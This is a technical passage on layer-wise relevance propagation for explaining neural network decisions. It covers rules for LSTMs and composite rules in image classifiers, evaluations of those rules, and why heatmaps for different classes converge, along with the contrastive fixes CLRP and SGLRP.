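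If the player collects two coins after the moneybag and each coin adds 1 to the prediction, LRP-all assigns a relevance of 1 to each coin and 0 to the moneybag, although the prediction would be zero without the moneybag. LRP-half assigns 0.5 to each coin and sends each coin's other 0.5 through the gate, so the moneybag can receive up to 1 in total. LRP-half is therefore more useful for rewarding the right moves.

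The evidence for LRP-half and LRP-prop here consists of a few example games, but it shows that the best rule depends on what a network has learned to store in its gates. In a standard LSTM, the current word enters both the gates and the candidate, so LRP-all can still reach it through the candidate. The modified LSTM has no such route for an event that acts only through a gate. Any version of LRP for gated networks, including the recurrent version of SLRP, has to handle these products of gates and signals.

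### A network that reads a question and looks at an image

LRP can explain networks that combine recurrent and convolutional parts, because each layer needs only its own activations and the relevance of the layer above. Samek and colleagues apply it to a network that answers questions about scenes like those in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. The network chose from 28 possible answers and was right 93.3% of the time.

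It has three main parts:

1. A four-layer convolutional network turns the image into a grid of positions, each with its own list of activations.
2. An LSTM reads the question one word at a time. Its final state, a list of 128 numbers, represents the whole question.
3. A relation network takes every pair of positions in the grid together with the final state of the LSTM. It processes each pair separately and adds up the results, and a few more layers then choose the answer.

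The backward pass starts with the score of the predicted answer. At the sum over pairs, each pair receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution. The relation network then divides each pair's share among its two positions and the question. The LSTM's final state, which represents the question, is part of every pair, so it receives relevance from all of them. This relevance passes back through the LSTM to the words, while the relevance of the positions passes back through the convolutional layers to the pixels.

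Samek and colleagues use the z+-rule in the convolutional and relation networks. In the LSTM, they use LRP-all for the products and the epsilon rule for the weighted sums. This produces two heatmaps for one answer, one over the question and one over the image.

To check the heatmaps over questions, they counted how often each word ranked among the three most relevant. For questions that ask how many objects there are, the top words included "how" and "what" for LRP and occlusion, and "the", "objects" and "things" for gradient times input. For questions that ask whether two objects have the same shape, "shape" was the top word for LRP and occlusion but was not in the top three for gradient times input. This test assumes that the network relies on the words a person would consider important, so it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic problems.

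In individual questions, gradient times input tended to give more relevance to the last few words. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the forget gate making gradients vanish. LRP could give high relevance to "color" even at the beginning of a long question. Forget gates also reduce relevance under LRP-all, so the slope of tanh may explain part of the difference. Samek and colleagues found no method clearly better when they compared the heatmaps over single questions by eye.

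The image heatmaps were more useful for explaining mistakes. One question asked for the colour of a small purple object that was mostly hidden behind a grey cube. The network answered "gray", and the LRP heatmap marked the cube. In another case, the correct object was a grey sphere in front of a cylinder, but the network answered "yellow" and the heatmap marked a yellow sphere. The network had identified that sphere's colour correctly but chosen the wrong object, apparently because it misinterpreted "in front of". Gradient times input gave less distinct heatmaps for the same images and assigned some relevance to the empty background.

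## Does it help to use different rules in different layers?

For an image classifier such as VGG-16, the usual composite looks like this:

| Part of the network | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Epsilon rule with a small ε, or LRP-0 |
| Convolutional layers | Gamma or alpha-beta rule, including the z+-rule |
| First layer, at the pixels | zB-rule or flat rule |

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights.

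Researchers adopted composites, which use different rules in different layers, because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure whether the heatmaps actually were better, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

### Why each part gets its own rule

The top layers combine features into class scores, and the same feature can support one class and count against another. Suppose a network detects stripes with an activation of 3, and their weight is 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". LRP-0 and the epsilon rule can show that the stripes lower the dog score by 3, but the z+-rule would give them no relevance for "dog".

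Keeping both signs becomes a problem in deep networks because large positive and negative messages can build up. If their total size grew by half at each layer, it would be 3.4 times the score after the three fully connected layers of VGG-16, but about 657 times the score after all sixteen weighted layers. The convolutional layers therefore need a rule that limits this growth, such as the z+-rule, which keeps the total size from growing.

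Rules that favour positive contributions also suit convolutional filters followed by ReLU, which activate when their pattern is present. These rules carry less information about the class, but by this point the top layers have already determined which filters support it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give another reason to avoid the alpha-beta rule at the output. The rule assumes positive activations, but a class score can be negative, which can reverse the sign of all the relevance in the layers below.

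At the pixel layer, the zB-rule accounts for the range of possible colour values, while the flat rule ignores the values. Each neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 receives 27 inputs, from 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so the flat rule gives each input 1/27 of the neuron's relevance. This blurs the heatmap slightly. Using the flat rule in more layers blurs it further, so users can choose between fine detail and a rough outline of the relevant region.

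### A cat and a dog in one photograph

Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. They explained the VGG-16 scores for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" using several methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | Noisy, with much the same areas marked for both classes |
| z+-rule in every layer | Cleaner, but still much the same areas for both classes |
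| Composite without the flat rule | Fine details of the chosen animal, such as the cat's fur pattern |
| Composite with the flat rule in the lowest three convolutional layers | The chosen animal, in less detail |
| Composite with the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers | A coarse patch over the chosen animal |

The composites also marked evidence against the chosen class in blue. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguished the two classes, and neither did PatternAttribution, which uses training data to estimate which part of a neuron's input carries useful signal.

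VGG-16 was trained on photographs with only one label each, but the composites show that it can still distinguish the two animals. At least in this example, then, the single-rule heatmaps fail to separate them because of the explanation method.

### Relevance inside the labelled object

For a larger test, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object. They also calculated a weighted score:

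weighted score = share of relevance inside the box × (image area / box area)

If a box covers 20% of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, the weighted score is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A map with equal relevance everywhere always scores 1. The weighting gives more influence to small objects, which are harder to locate.

The experiments used CaffeNet with about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. Many of these images contain several kinds of object, so there were about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class to explain. The experiments also used VGG-16, a deeper network, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each.

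| Method | Pascal VOC, weighted | Pascal VOC, share | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at the pixels | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
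| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 0.470 | 1.64 | 0.710 |
| Alpha-beta in every layer, α = 2 | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| z+-rule in every layer | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| PatternAttribution | – | – | 1.59 | 0.698 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

(The published ImageNet results list the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 twice and omit the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule. The scores of 1.80 and 0.693 most likely belong to this composite.)

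On Pascal VOC, all four composites did better than every other method, and the difference was largest for small objects. When the object's bounding box covered at most a quarter of the image, the best composite placed 31% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 16% for the z+-rule and 10% for a map that spreads relevance evenly.

The advantage of composites is less clear on ImageNet than on Pascal VOC, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform the other methods on both. On ImageNet, only the composite that combined α = 2 with the flat rule had a higher unweighted share than guided backpropagation, and by just 0.004. The other three composites did worse on this measure than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2. A likely reason is that a method can score well on ImageNet's single-object photographs by marking whatever stands out, whereas scoring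 well on Pascal VOC also requires marking the right object. The results therefore support composites mainly for separating classes within an image.

Relative to the other methods, LRP-0 did worse on ImageNet than on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients in the deeper VGG-16.

### Could composite rules hide a reliance on the background?

A faithful heatmap can get a low localisation score when the network relies on the background. Researchers who choose rules by this score could therefore pick a composite that marks a boat even though the network recognises boats by the water.

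Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a network that relies mainly on the object. To check this, they replaced either the inside or the outside of each box with the average colour and measured the change in the class score. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background, especially for small objects. The networks therefore relied mostly on the object on average, but the background could still matter more for some classes.

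Deletion tests provide a better reply because they don't use the boxes. If a composite marked the boat while the network relied on the water, deleting the marked regions would lower the score slowly. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, ran such a test on 50 ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images per class. They replaced the most relevant regions with blurred ones and compared the z+-rule in every layer with two composites. One composite combined the epsilon rule with the z+-rule, and the other combined it with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). The average drops in the score, where higher is better, were:

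| Network | z+-rule everywhere | Epsilon and z+ | Epsilon and alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The composite of epsilon and z+ did slightly better than the z+-rule on all four networks, which is evidence that composites do more than produce more attractive pictures. However, the z+-rule is easy to beat, since it also came last in the 2016 deletion tests on networks with local renormalisation. Because the composite was compared with only one rule, the result can't establish the claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that composites are more faithful than any single rule.

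A composite that works well on one network can work poorly on another. In the test, the composite with the alpha-beta rule was the best or joint best on three networks but did much worse than the z+-rule on EfficientNet-B0.

Pahde and colleagues obtained these figures after merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers. For the z+-rule on DenseNet-121, merging raised the average drop from 0.15 to 0.31. Preparing the network this way can therefore matter much more than the choice between these rules.

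The composites had a clearer advantage in making the heatmap depend on the class. Pahde and colleagues measured how similar each heatmap was to one for a randomly chosen other class, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. The z+-rule scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on the four networks, while the composites scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

### Searching for the best γ in each layer

Rules such as gamma and alpha-beta have parameters, which users have often set by looking at heatmaps. Pahde and colleagues instead tested 2,592 settings on VGG-13, a slightly smaller version of VGG-16. They divided the network into four groups of layers (low, middle and high convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers) and tried a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10 in each group. They tested each of the resulting 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with and without merging batch normalisation.

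The effect of γ depended on the layer. In the lowest layers, it most affected whether heatmaps stayed stable when the image changed slightly. In the fully connected layers, it most affected how much heatmaps changed with the class. High values in the lowest layers made heatmaps less noisy, more faithful, better localised and sparser, with relevance concentrated on fewer pixels. These results support the usual practice of favouring positive contributions in layers near the input and treating the top layers separately.

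The search found no single best setting, because a different combination did best on each measure. A user therefore has to decide which property matters most before tuning.

### EVO-LRP

A grid becomes impractical when every layer has its own parameter. With six values for each of the 16 weighted layers of VGG-16, there would be 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, use an evolutionary search instead:

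1. Draw a set of candidate parameters at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Make heatmaps with each candidate and score them on a chosen measure.
3. Shift and reshape the distribution towards the candidates that scored best.
4. Draw new candidates and repeat.

The search doesn't need a gradient of the measure, so it can use measures that involve deleting pixels. Zhang and colleagues used 100 candidates per round for up to 300 rounds and tuned on 64 ImageNet images. In their main experiments, all layers of VGG-16 used the same rule, but each layer had its own value of α or ε.

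They tuned for three properties. Faithfulness was the correlation between a region's relevance and the network's output after hiding that region. The other two were sparseness and sensitivity, which measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The results on ImageNet validation images were:

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
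|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Epsilon, tuned | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LRP-0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an image. LIME's faithfulness varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 2.07.

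The tuned alpha-beta rule did well on all three measures, but the faithfulness scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines them as absolute correlations, which can't exceed 1, so the values of 1.46 and 2.24 must come from a different calculation. Tuning the epsilon rule for faithfulness gave a slightly worse result than LRP-0, which is odd because the two rules are almost identical when ε is very small. A successful search should have found a setting at least as good as LRP-0.

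LRP-0 was the only other form of LRP in the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether evolutionary tuning improves on a standard composite, or even on an untuned alpha-beta rule.

Zhang and colleagues also let the search choose a different rule for each layer. These composites did not consistently improve on a single rule with a separate parameter value for each layer, and the search took a lot of computation and was difficult to tune. This may be because the search couldn't explore so many combinations. It may also be because part of the benefit of composites comes from treating layers differently, which a single rule with varying parameters can also do.

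Tuning the alpha-beta rule for faithfulness or low sensitivity produced heatmaps that highlighted broad regions, while tuning it for sparseness produced outlines of objects. To make the heatmaps that separated a French loaf from a wine bottle, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a map for all classes together, so tuning alone does not explain how specific those heatmaps are.

### How extreme settings damage a heatmap

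*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how large relevance values can become under different settings. Users who average heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, for example with slightly different colours, need more copies for a reliable average when the range of possible values is wider.

With a starting relevance of 1, the z+-rule keeps every value between 0 and 1, however deep the network is and however large its weights are. For the alpha-beta rule with β above 0, Binder and colleagues prove that the range in a network of n layers is at most

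2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With β = 1, this gives 3 for one layer, 12 for two and 48 for three. These are worst cases, and the bound is not tight. The absolute values of a neuron's messages add up to at most three times the absolute value of its relevance, which gives 27 after three layers. Under either bound, a large β allows positive and negative relevance to grow quickly with depth.

The gamma rule has the opposite problem, because a small γ can be dangerous. Write P for the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N for the size of the sum of its negative ones. If activations are not negative, the rule divides by

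(1 + γ)P − N

which can be close to zero. Suppose that P = 1 and N = 10:

| γ | Denominator | Positive messages, total | Negative messages, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

The totals are multiples of the neuron's relevance. ReLU would normally switch off a neuron whose negative contributions are so much larger than its positive ones, and it would then have no relevance to pass on. But a large bias can keep it active, and some networks use activation functions that let negative values through. To limit the size of the messages, Binder and colleagues require γ to be greater than 1 and large enough that

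√γ · P > N

for every neuron with positive contributions. In the example, γ would have to be greater than 100. They suggest that this condition could help users to choose γ.

Binder and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It includes lifted gamma, an automatically tuned form of the rule. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny. Swin is a transformer, a type of network that relates different parts of an image to one another. Explanations of these networks became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For a photograph of a tricycle, the supplement shows γ = 10 as too low for Swin and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. The highest value that Pahde and colleagues tried on VGG-13 was 10,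 so a range that suits one network may not suit another.

Binder and colleagues also tested how quickly averages become stable. For each image, they made two separate sets of altered copies, averaged the heatmaps in each set, rescaled both averages to the same overall size and measured the distance between them. The table divides the median distance for the gradient by the median distance for LRP, using 100 copies with altered colours. A value above 1 means that LRP was more stable:

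| Network | z+-rule | Gamma (γ = 1,000) | Lifted gamma (γ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Automatic tuning made the gamma rule much more stable on all three networks, although it was slightly less stable than the gradient on EfficientNet. The results for the ordinary gamma rule are less certain because they seem to depend heavily on details of the experiment. In the 2025 version, the corresponding values were 4.0 for EfficientNet and 2.8 for ResNet-50.

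On ResNet-50, lifted gamma behaved almost exactly like the z+-rule. With no rescaling, and random noise instead of colour changes, both were 433.5 times as stable as the gradient for 25 copies. Automatic tuning probably made γ so large that the two rules were nearly the same. If so, using lifted gamma in every layer could produce near-identical heatmaps for different classes, as the z+-rule does, so tuning for stability doesn't remove the need for a different rule near the output.

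### Networks and tasks that need other rules

The usual composite comes from image classification and may not suit other problems. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tests single rules on networks that process nodes and the links between them, using artificial data in which the nodes that determine the answer are known. When these nodes formed a clear pattern, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked one of them first and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on them. The alpha-beta and z+ rules did worse. When the signal was in very few nodes, every rule did poorly, and the top-ranked node was correct in only about 27% to 33% of cases.

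The choice of rules also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Higgs and colleagues warn that rules favouring positive contributions can distort explanations of weather and climate forecasts, which depend on a balance between opposing influences. They suggest these rules may still help identify what drives an extreme event, such as a heatwave.

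## Why do heatmaps for different classes look alike?

VGG-16 can recognise a zebra and an elephant in the same photograph. A method is class-discriminative if its heatmap marks the right object for each class, here the zebra for "zebra" and the elephant for "African elephant". LRP with the z+-rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only, is not class-discriminative, because when Gu and colleagues used it on these two classes, the heatmaps were nearly identical and both showed both animals.

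Gu and colleagues found the same problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top 100. All four heatmaps looked almost the same. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a single image. After they scaled both heatmaps to values between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of the difference, a measure based on absolute differences, was only 0.000371.

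The problem is easy to overlook because most test photographs show one object. A heatmap that marks the only animal in a picture looks right whichever animal the user asks about. Sixt and colleagues add that the problem may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local details may be enough to explain the diagnosis and there is little conflicting evidence.

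### Active neurons and pooling choices

Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the forward pass, which determines which ReLU neurons are active and which position in each max-pooling window has the largest activation. In the backward pass, a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance, and a pooling neuron sends all its relevance to the position with the largest activation. The image determines the active neurons and these positions before the user picks a class, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class. Gu and colleagues conclude that the same pattern must appear in every heatmap.

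This argument explains where relevance can go, but not how much goes there, so two heatmaps could cover the same pixels with very different values. LRP-0 passes relevance through the same active neurons and pooling choices, but its values still depend on the class, because it equals gradient times input and each class has its own gradient. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation altogether for the z+-rule. The shared neurons may still account for some of the overlap, since LRP-0 also marked largely the same areas for the cat and the dog in the photograph that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used.

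### Repeated mixing

Sixt and colleagues explain the near-identical values by what the z+-rule does over many layers. Under this rule, each neuron divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and that add up to one. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and that the shares are the same in each layer:

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
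| To lower neuron 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

These four numbers form a 2×2 matrix, and passing relevance through several layers means multiplying such matrices. After two layers, for example, the share that travels from the first neuron at the top to the first neuron at the bottom is 0.6·0.6 + 0.3·0.4 = 0.48. The next table shows how relevance is spread over the two lower neurons, depending on where it started:

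| Layers | Start at neuron 1 | Start at neuron 2 | Difference in first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 | 0.002 |

If the two neurons at the top are classes with scores of 10 and 6, the heatmaps after five layers are (4.30, 5.70) and (2.57, 3.43). They differ in strength but hardly at all in pattern, and the difference in strength disappears when a program rescales each heatmap for display.

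A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Multiplying such a matrix by any starting relevance gives a multiple of that column. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows. The columns of the first matrix can be pictured as arrows that form the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these arrows in non-negative amounts, so the new arrows lie inside the cone. With more multiplications, the cone shrinks toward a single direction. In their simulations, it shrank exponentially fast.

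The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, whereas a real network has a finite number of layers. It also excludes limits with a zero column or two perpendicular columns. Two columns are perpendicular when their neurons pass relevance to entirely different neurons in the layer below, as neurons at distant positions in a convolutional layer do. Convergence is therefore slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. Where the filters cover only one position, convergence happens separately at each position.

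Negative shares can prevent convergence. Suppose that each neuron sends twice its relevance to one lower neuron and minus its relevance to the other, as LRP-0 might:

| Layers | Start at neuron 1 | Start at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| 2 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |

The two patterns become less alike, but the total of their absolute values grows from 3 to 9 in one layer. The negative messages that keep the classes distinct therefore also make LRP-0 heatmaps noisy.

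### How strongly real networks converge

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the top with two sets of random numbers and passed both back through the network. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if the two have exactly the same pattern and 0 if they are perpendicular. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images and five random starts per image.

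The similarity rose to at least 0.99 with every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, though one version of the alpha-beta rule converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+-rule was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it sends negative messages. Avoiding convergence therefore requires negative messages, but they are not always enough. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Higher values of α and β can prevent convergence, but they make the heatmaps rather noisy.

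The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on DeepLIFT. Sixt and colleagues stopped the method's positive and negative relevance from influencing each other and changed nothing else. The modified method converged, as their theory predicts.

In VGG-16, a composite rule that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers preserves the differences between classes until relevance reaches the convolutional layers, where convergence begins. By then, each position on the image has its own amount of relevance. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the top layers can still make one region brighter and another darker, but can't change which details stand out within a region. These differences in brightness are enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it.

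ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image. In their measurements, composites did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50. The heatmaps themselves may differ more between classes than this suggests, since Pahde and colleagues later found that composites made heatmaps depend much more on the class in all four networks they tested, including ResNet-18.

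An unrolled recurrent network has at least one layer per step, so the z+-rule should converge in it too. Sixt and colleagues expect this from their theorem but did not measure it. The usual rules for LSTMs are less prone to this convergence because the epsilon rule keeps negative contributions. Gradients do not converge in this way, which is one reason to combine them with relevance, as SLRP does.

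### Why the shared pattern resembles the image

Convergence explains why all classes get the same pattern, but not why that pattern looks like the objects in the photograph. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes that methods such as guided backpropagation and the z+-rule largely reproduce the input.

In a layer with random weights, each neuron's weights form a vector, and a ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its vector points more towards the input than away from it. The gradient adds up the vectors of the active neurons, some with a positive factor and some with a negative one, so they partly cancel. Guided backpropagation drops those with a negative factor. The remaining vectors all point roughly towards the input, and with enough neurons their components perpendicular to the input cancel,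 so the sum is close to a copy of the image.

Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer and many neurons. Randomising the weights would hardly change a heatmap of this kind. The heatmap could still do well in a deletion test, because removing an image's strongest features usually harms the prediction.

The argument is weaker for the z+-rule than for guided backpropagation because Zheng and colleagues ignore the rule's normalisation. They reason that it would only change the heatmap's overall scale, but the rule divides by a different sum at each neuron, so omitting the division can also change the pattern.

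### Contrastive LRP

Although the heatmaps for two classes look alike, they are not exactly equal. Gu and colleagues observed that the pixels specific to a class receive slightly more relevance in its own heatmap than in the heatmaps of other classes. Their method, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP), makes a second heatmap for the opposite of the class, such as "not zebra", and subtracts it from the first:

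R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_opposite)

The method subtracts the heatmap for the class's opposite from the heatmap for the class and replaces negative results with zero, so only pixels that matter more for the class than for its opposite remain. Both heatmaps start from the same amount of relevance, and the z+-rule conserves it, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction.

Gu and colleagues build the opposite class in two ways. The first divides the target class's score equally among all other output neurons, so with 1,000 classes each of the other 999 starts with 1/999 of the score.

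The second way keeps the score on the target's own output neuron but reverses the sign of every weight that feeds it. Suppose that stripes contribute 4 to the zebra score, a mane contributes 2 and a trunk contributes −3, for a score of 3:

| | Stripes | Mane | Trunk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Relevance for "zebra" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance for "not zebra" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
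| Difference | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

With the signs reversed, only the trunk has a positive contribution, so it receives all the relevance for "not zebra". The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 1 would give the values in the last row. This version of CLRP therefore amounts to using that rule in the top layer and the z+-rule below it, and then removing negative values at the pixels.

The second version of CLRP needs no other classes, so it can also explain a neuron inside the network. Gu and colleagues applied it to eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using a picture that the network classified as a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave almost the same heatmap for all eight. With CLRP, one neuron's heatmap marked a toy lion, another marked a gorilla and another marked a panda. When they covered the patch most relevant to one neuron, that neuron's activation often fell the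 most.

On photographs with several objects, CLRP always gave different heatmaps for different classes, but the highlighted areas did not always make sense to a person. Heatmaps for closely related classes were still similar.

### Softmax-gradient LRP

CLRP's first version treats all other classes alike. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, "elephant" gets no larger penalty than "teapot". Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, weight the penalties by probability instead. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the target's softmax probability with respect to each class score. Write pₜ for the probability of the target class and pₙ for that of another class n. The starting relevance is

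Rₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) for the target class

Rₙ = −pₜpₙ for every other class

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class as the target, this gives 0.7·0.3 = 0.21 for the target, and −0.7·0.2 = −0.14 and −0.7·0.1 = −0.07 for the other two classes. These values always add up to zero, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The z+-rule and the zB-rule then propagate the relevance down to the pixels, and SGLRP keeps only the positive part.

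All propagation rules used here give twice as much relevance to every pixel if the starting relevance doubles, and the results for several classes simply add up. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the heatmaps that the three classes would get from a starting relevance of 1 each. Before negative values are removed, the SGLRP heatmap in the example is

0.21 · (M₁ − ⅔M₂ − ⅓M₃)

and the first version of CLRP gives

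score · (M₁ − ½M₂ − ½M₃)

The two methods thus differ only in how they weight the other classes. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2020) describes both as the difference between a "target" map and a "rest" map. Its CLRP formula also rescales the "rest" map to match the "target" map. The version by Gu and colleagues doesn't need this step because relevance is conserved.

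The weights on the non-target classes matter more when there are many classes. If a network with 1,000 classes gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and the rest 0.1 in total, SGLRP puts 75% of the penalty for "zebra" on "elephant", while CLRP puts only 0.1% there. CLRP can still remove the elephant from the heatmap, but only because the z+-rule highlights the elephant for nearly every class.

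Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give a general reason for subtracting the explanations of other classes. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the score of one class and 1 to the score of another. Changing the network's weights so that the feature contributed 10 more to every class's score would leave the probabilities unchanged but alter the explanation of each score. The difference between the two contributions would still be 2. They prove that, for gradient methods, explaining the probability after softmax is equivalent to subtracting the explanations of the other classes with the weights that SGLRP uses.

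They nevertheless consider SGLRP insufficiently justified, because it starts from the softmax gradient alone and leaves out the class scores that ordinary LRP starts from. If the scores behind the three probabilities were 3.00, 1.75 and 1.05, subtracting the other two classes' ordinary LRP heatmaps from the first, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓, would mean starting from 3.00, −1.17 and −0.35. SGLRP's starting values of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07 are in different proportions. However, raising all three scores by the same amount would change the first set of values but not SGLRP's.

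### When subtraction erases part of the object

In ordinary LRP, the relevance of the pixels adds up to the class score. In CLRP and SGLRP, it adds up to zero until the last step, which discards the negative values. The remaining values measure how much the target class's heatmap differs from those of the other classes. If the heatmaps were identical, the result would be blank, however high the score. Users therefore can't read a pixel's value in CLRP or SGLRP as its share of the score.

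The strength of an SGLRP heatmap also depends on the probability the network assigns to the target class. The target's starting relevance is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at 0.999. Rescaling hides this effect in a single heatmap, but raw values still can't be compared between images.

Subtraction can also remove parts of the target object. Suppose that the three classes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are "zebra", "horse" and "elephant", and that the photograph shows a zebra and an elephant:

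| | Stripes | Zebra's legs | Elephant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for "zebra" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Heatmap for "horse" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Heatmap for "elephant" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| SGLRP before the last step | 0.077 | −0.035 | −0.042 | 0 |

The elephant correctly disappears from the heatmap, but so do the zebra's legs, which support "horse" even more than "zebra". Removing the legs is right if the heatmap is meant to explain why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse", but it is a mistake if the heatmap is meant to show what supports the zebra score.

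Iwana and colleagues point out that because CLRP weights all the other classes equally, a less probable class can cancel evidence for the target class. Suppose a neuron receives 50% of the relevance for the target class, "zebra", 20% of that for "horse" and 80% of that for "elephant". CLRP subtracts the average of 20% and 80%, which leaves nothing. SGLRP gives "elephant" less weight because it is less probable than "horse", so it subtracts only 40% and leaves 10%.

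SGLRP does poorly when the target object fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. Iwana and colleagues explain that in the second case, the penalties for the other classes overwhelm the target. CLRP has the same problem. The discarded negative values can also be uninformative. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* (2020) describes negative relevance that falls on irrelevant places, such as the corners of the image, instead of on the rival object.

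Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. In the first 2×2 example, the two heatmaps differ by about 0.002 after five layers, so a contrastive heatmap would be based on roughly 0.2% of the relevance. The remainder can still highlight the right animal, as the zebra and elephant pictures show, but rescaling it to full brightness makes the top layers' tiny influence look large.

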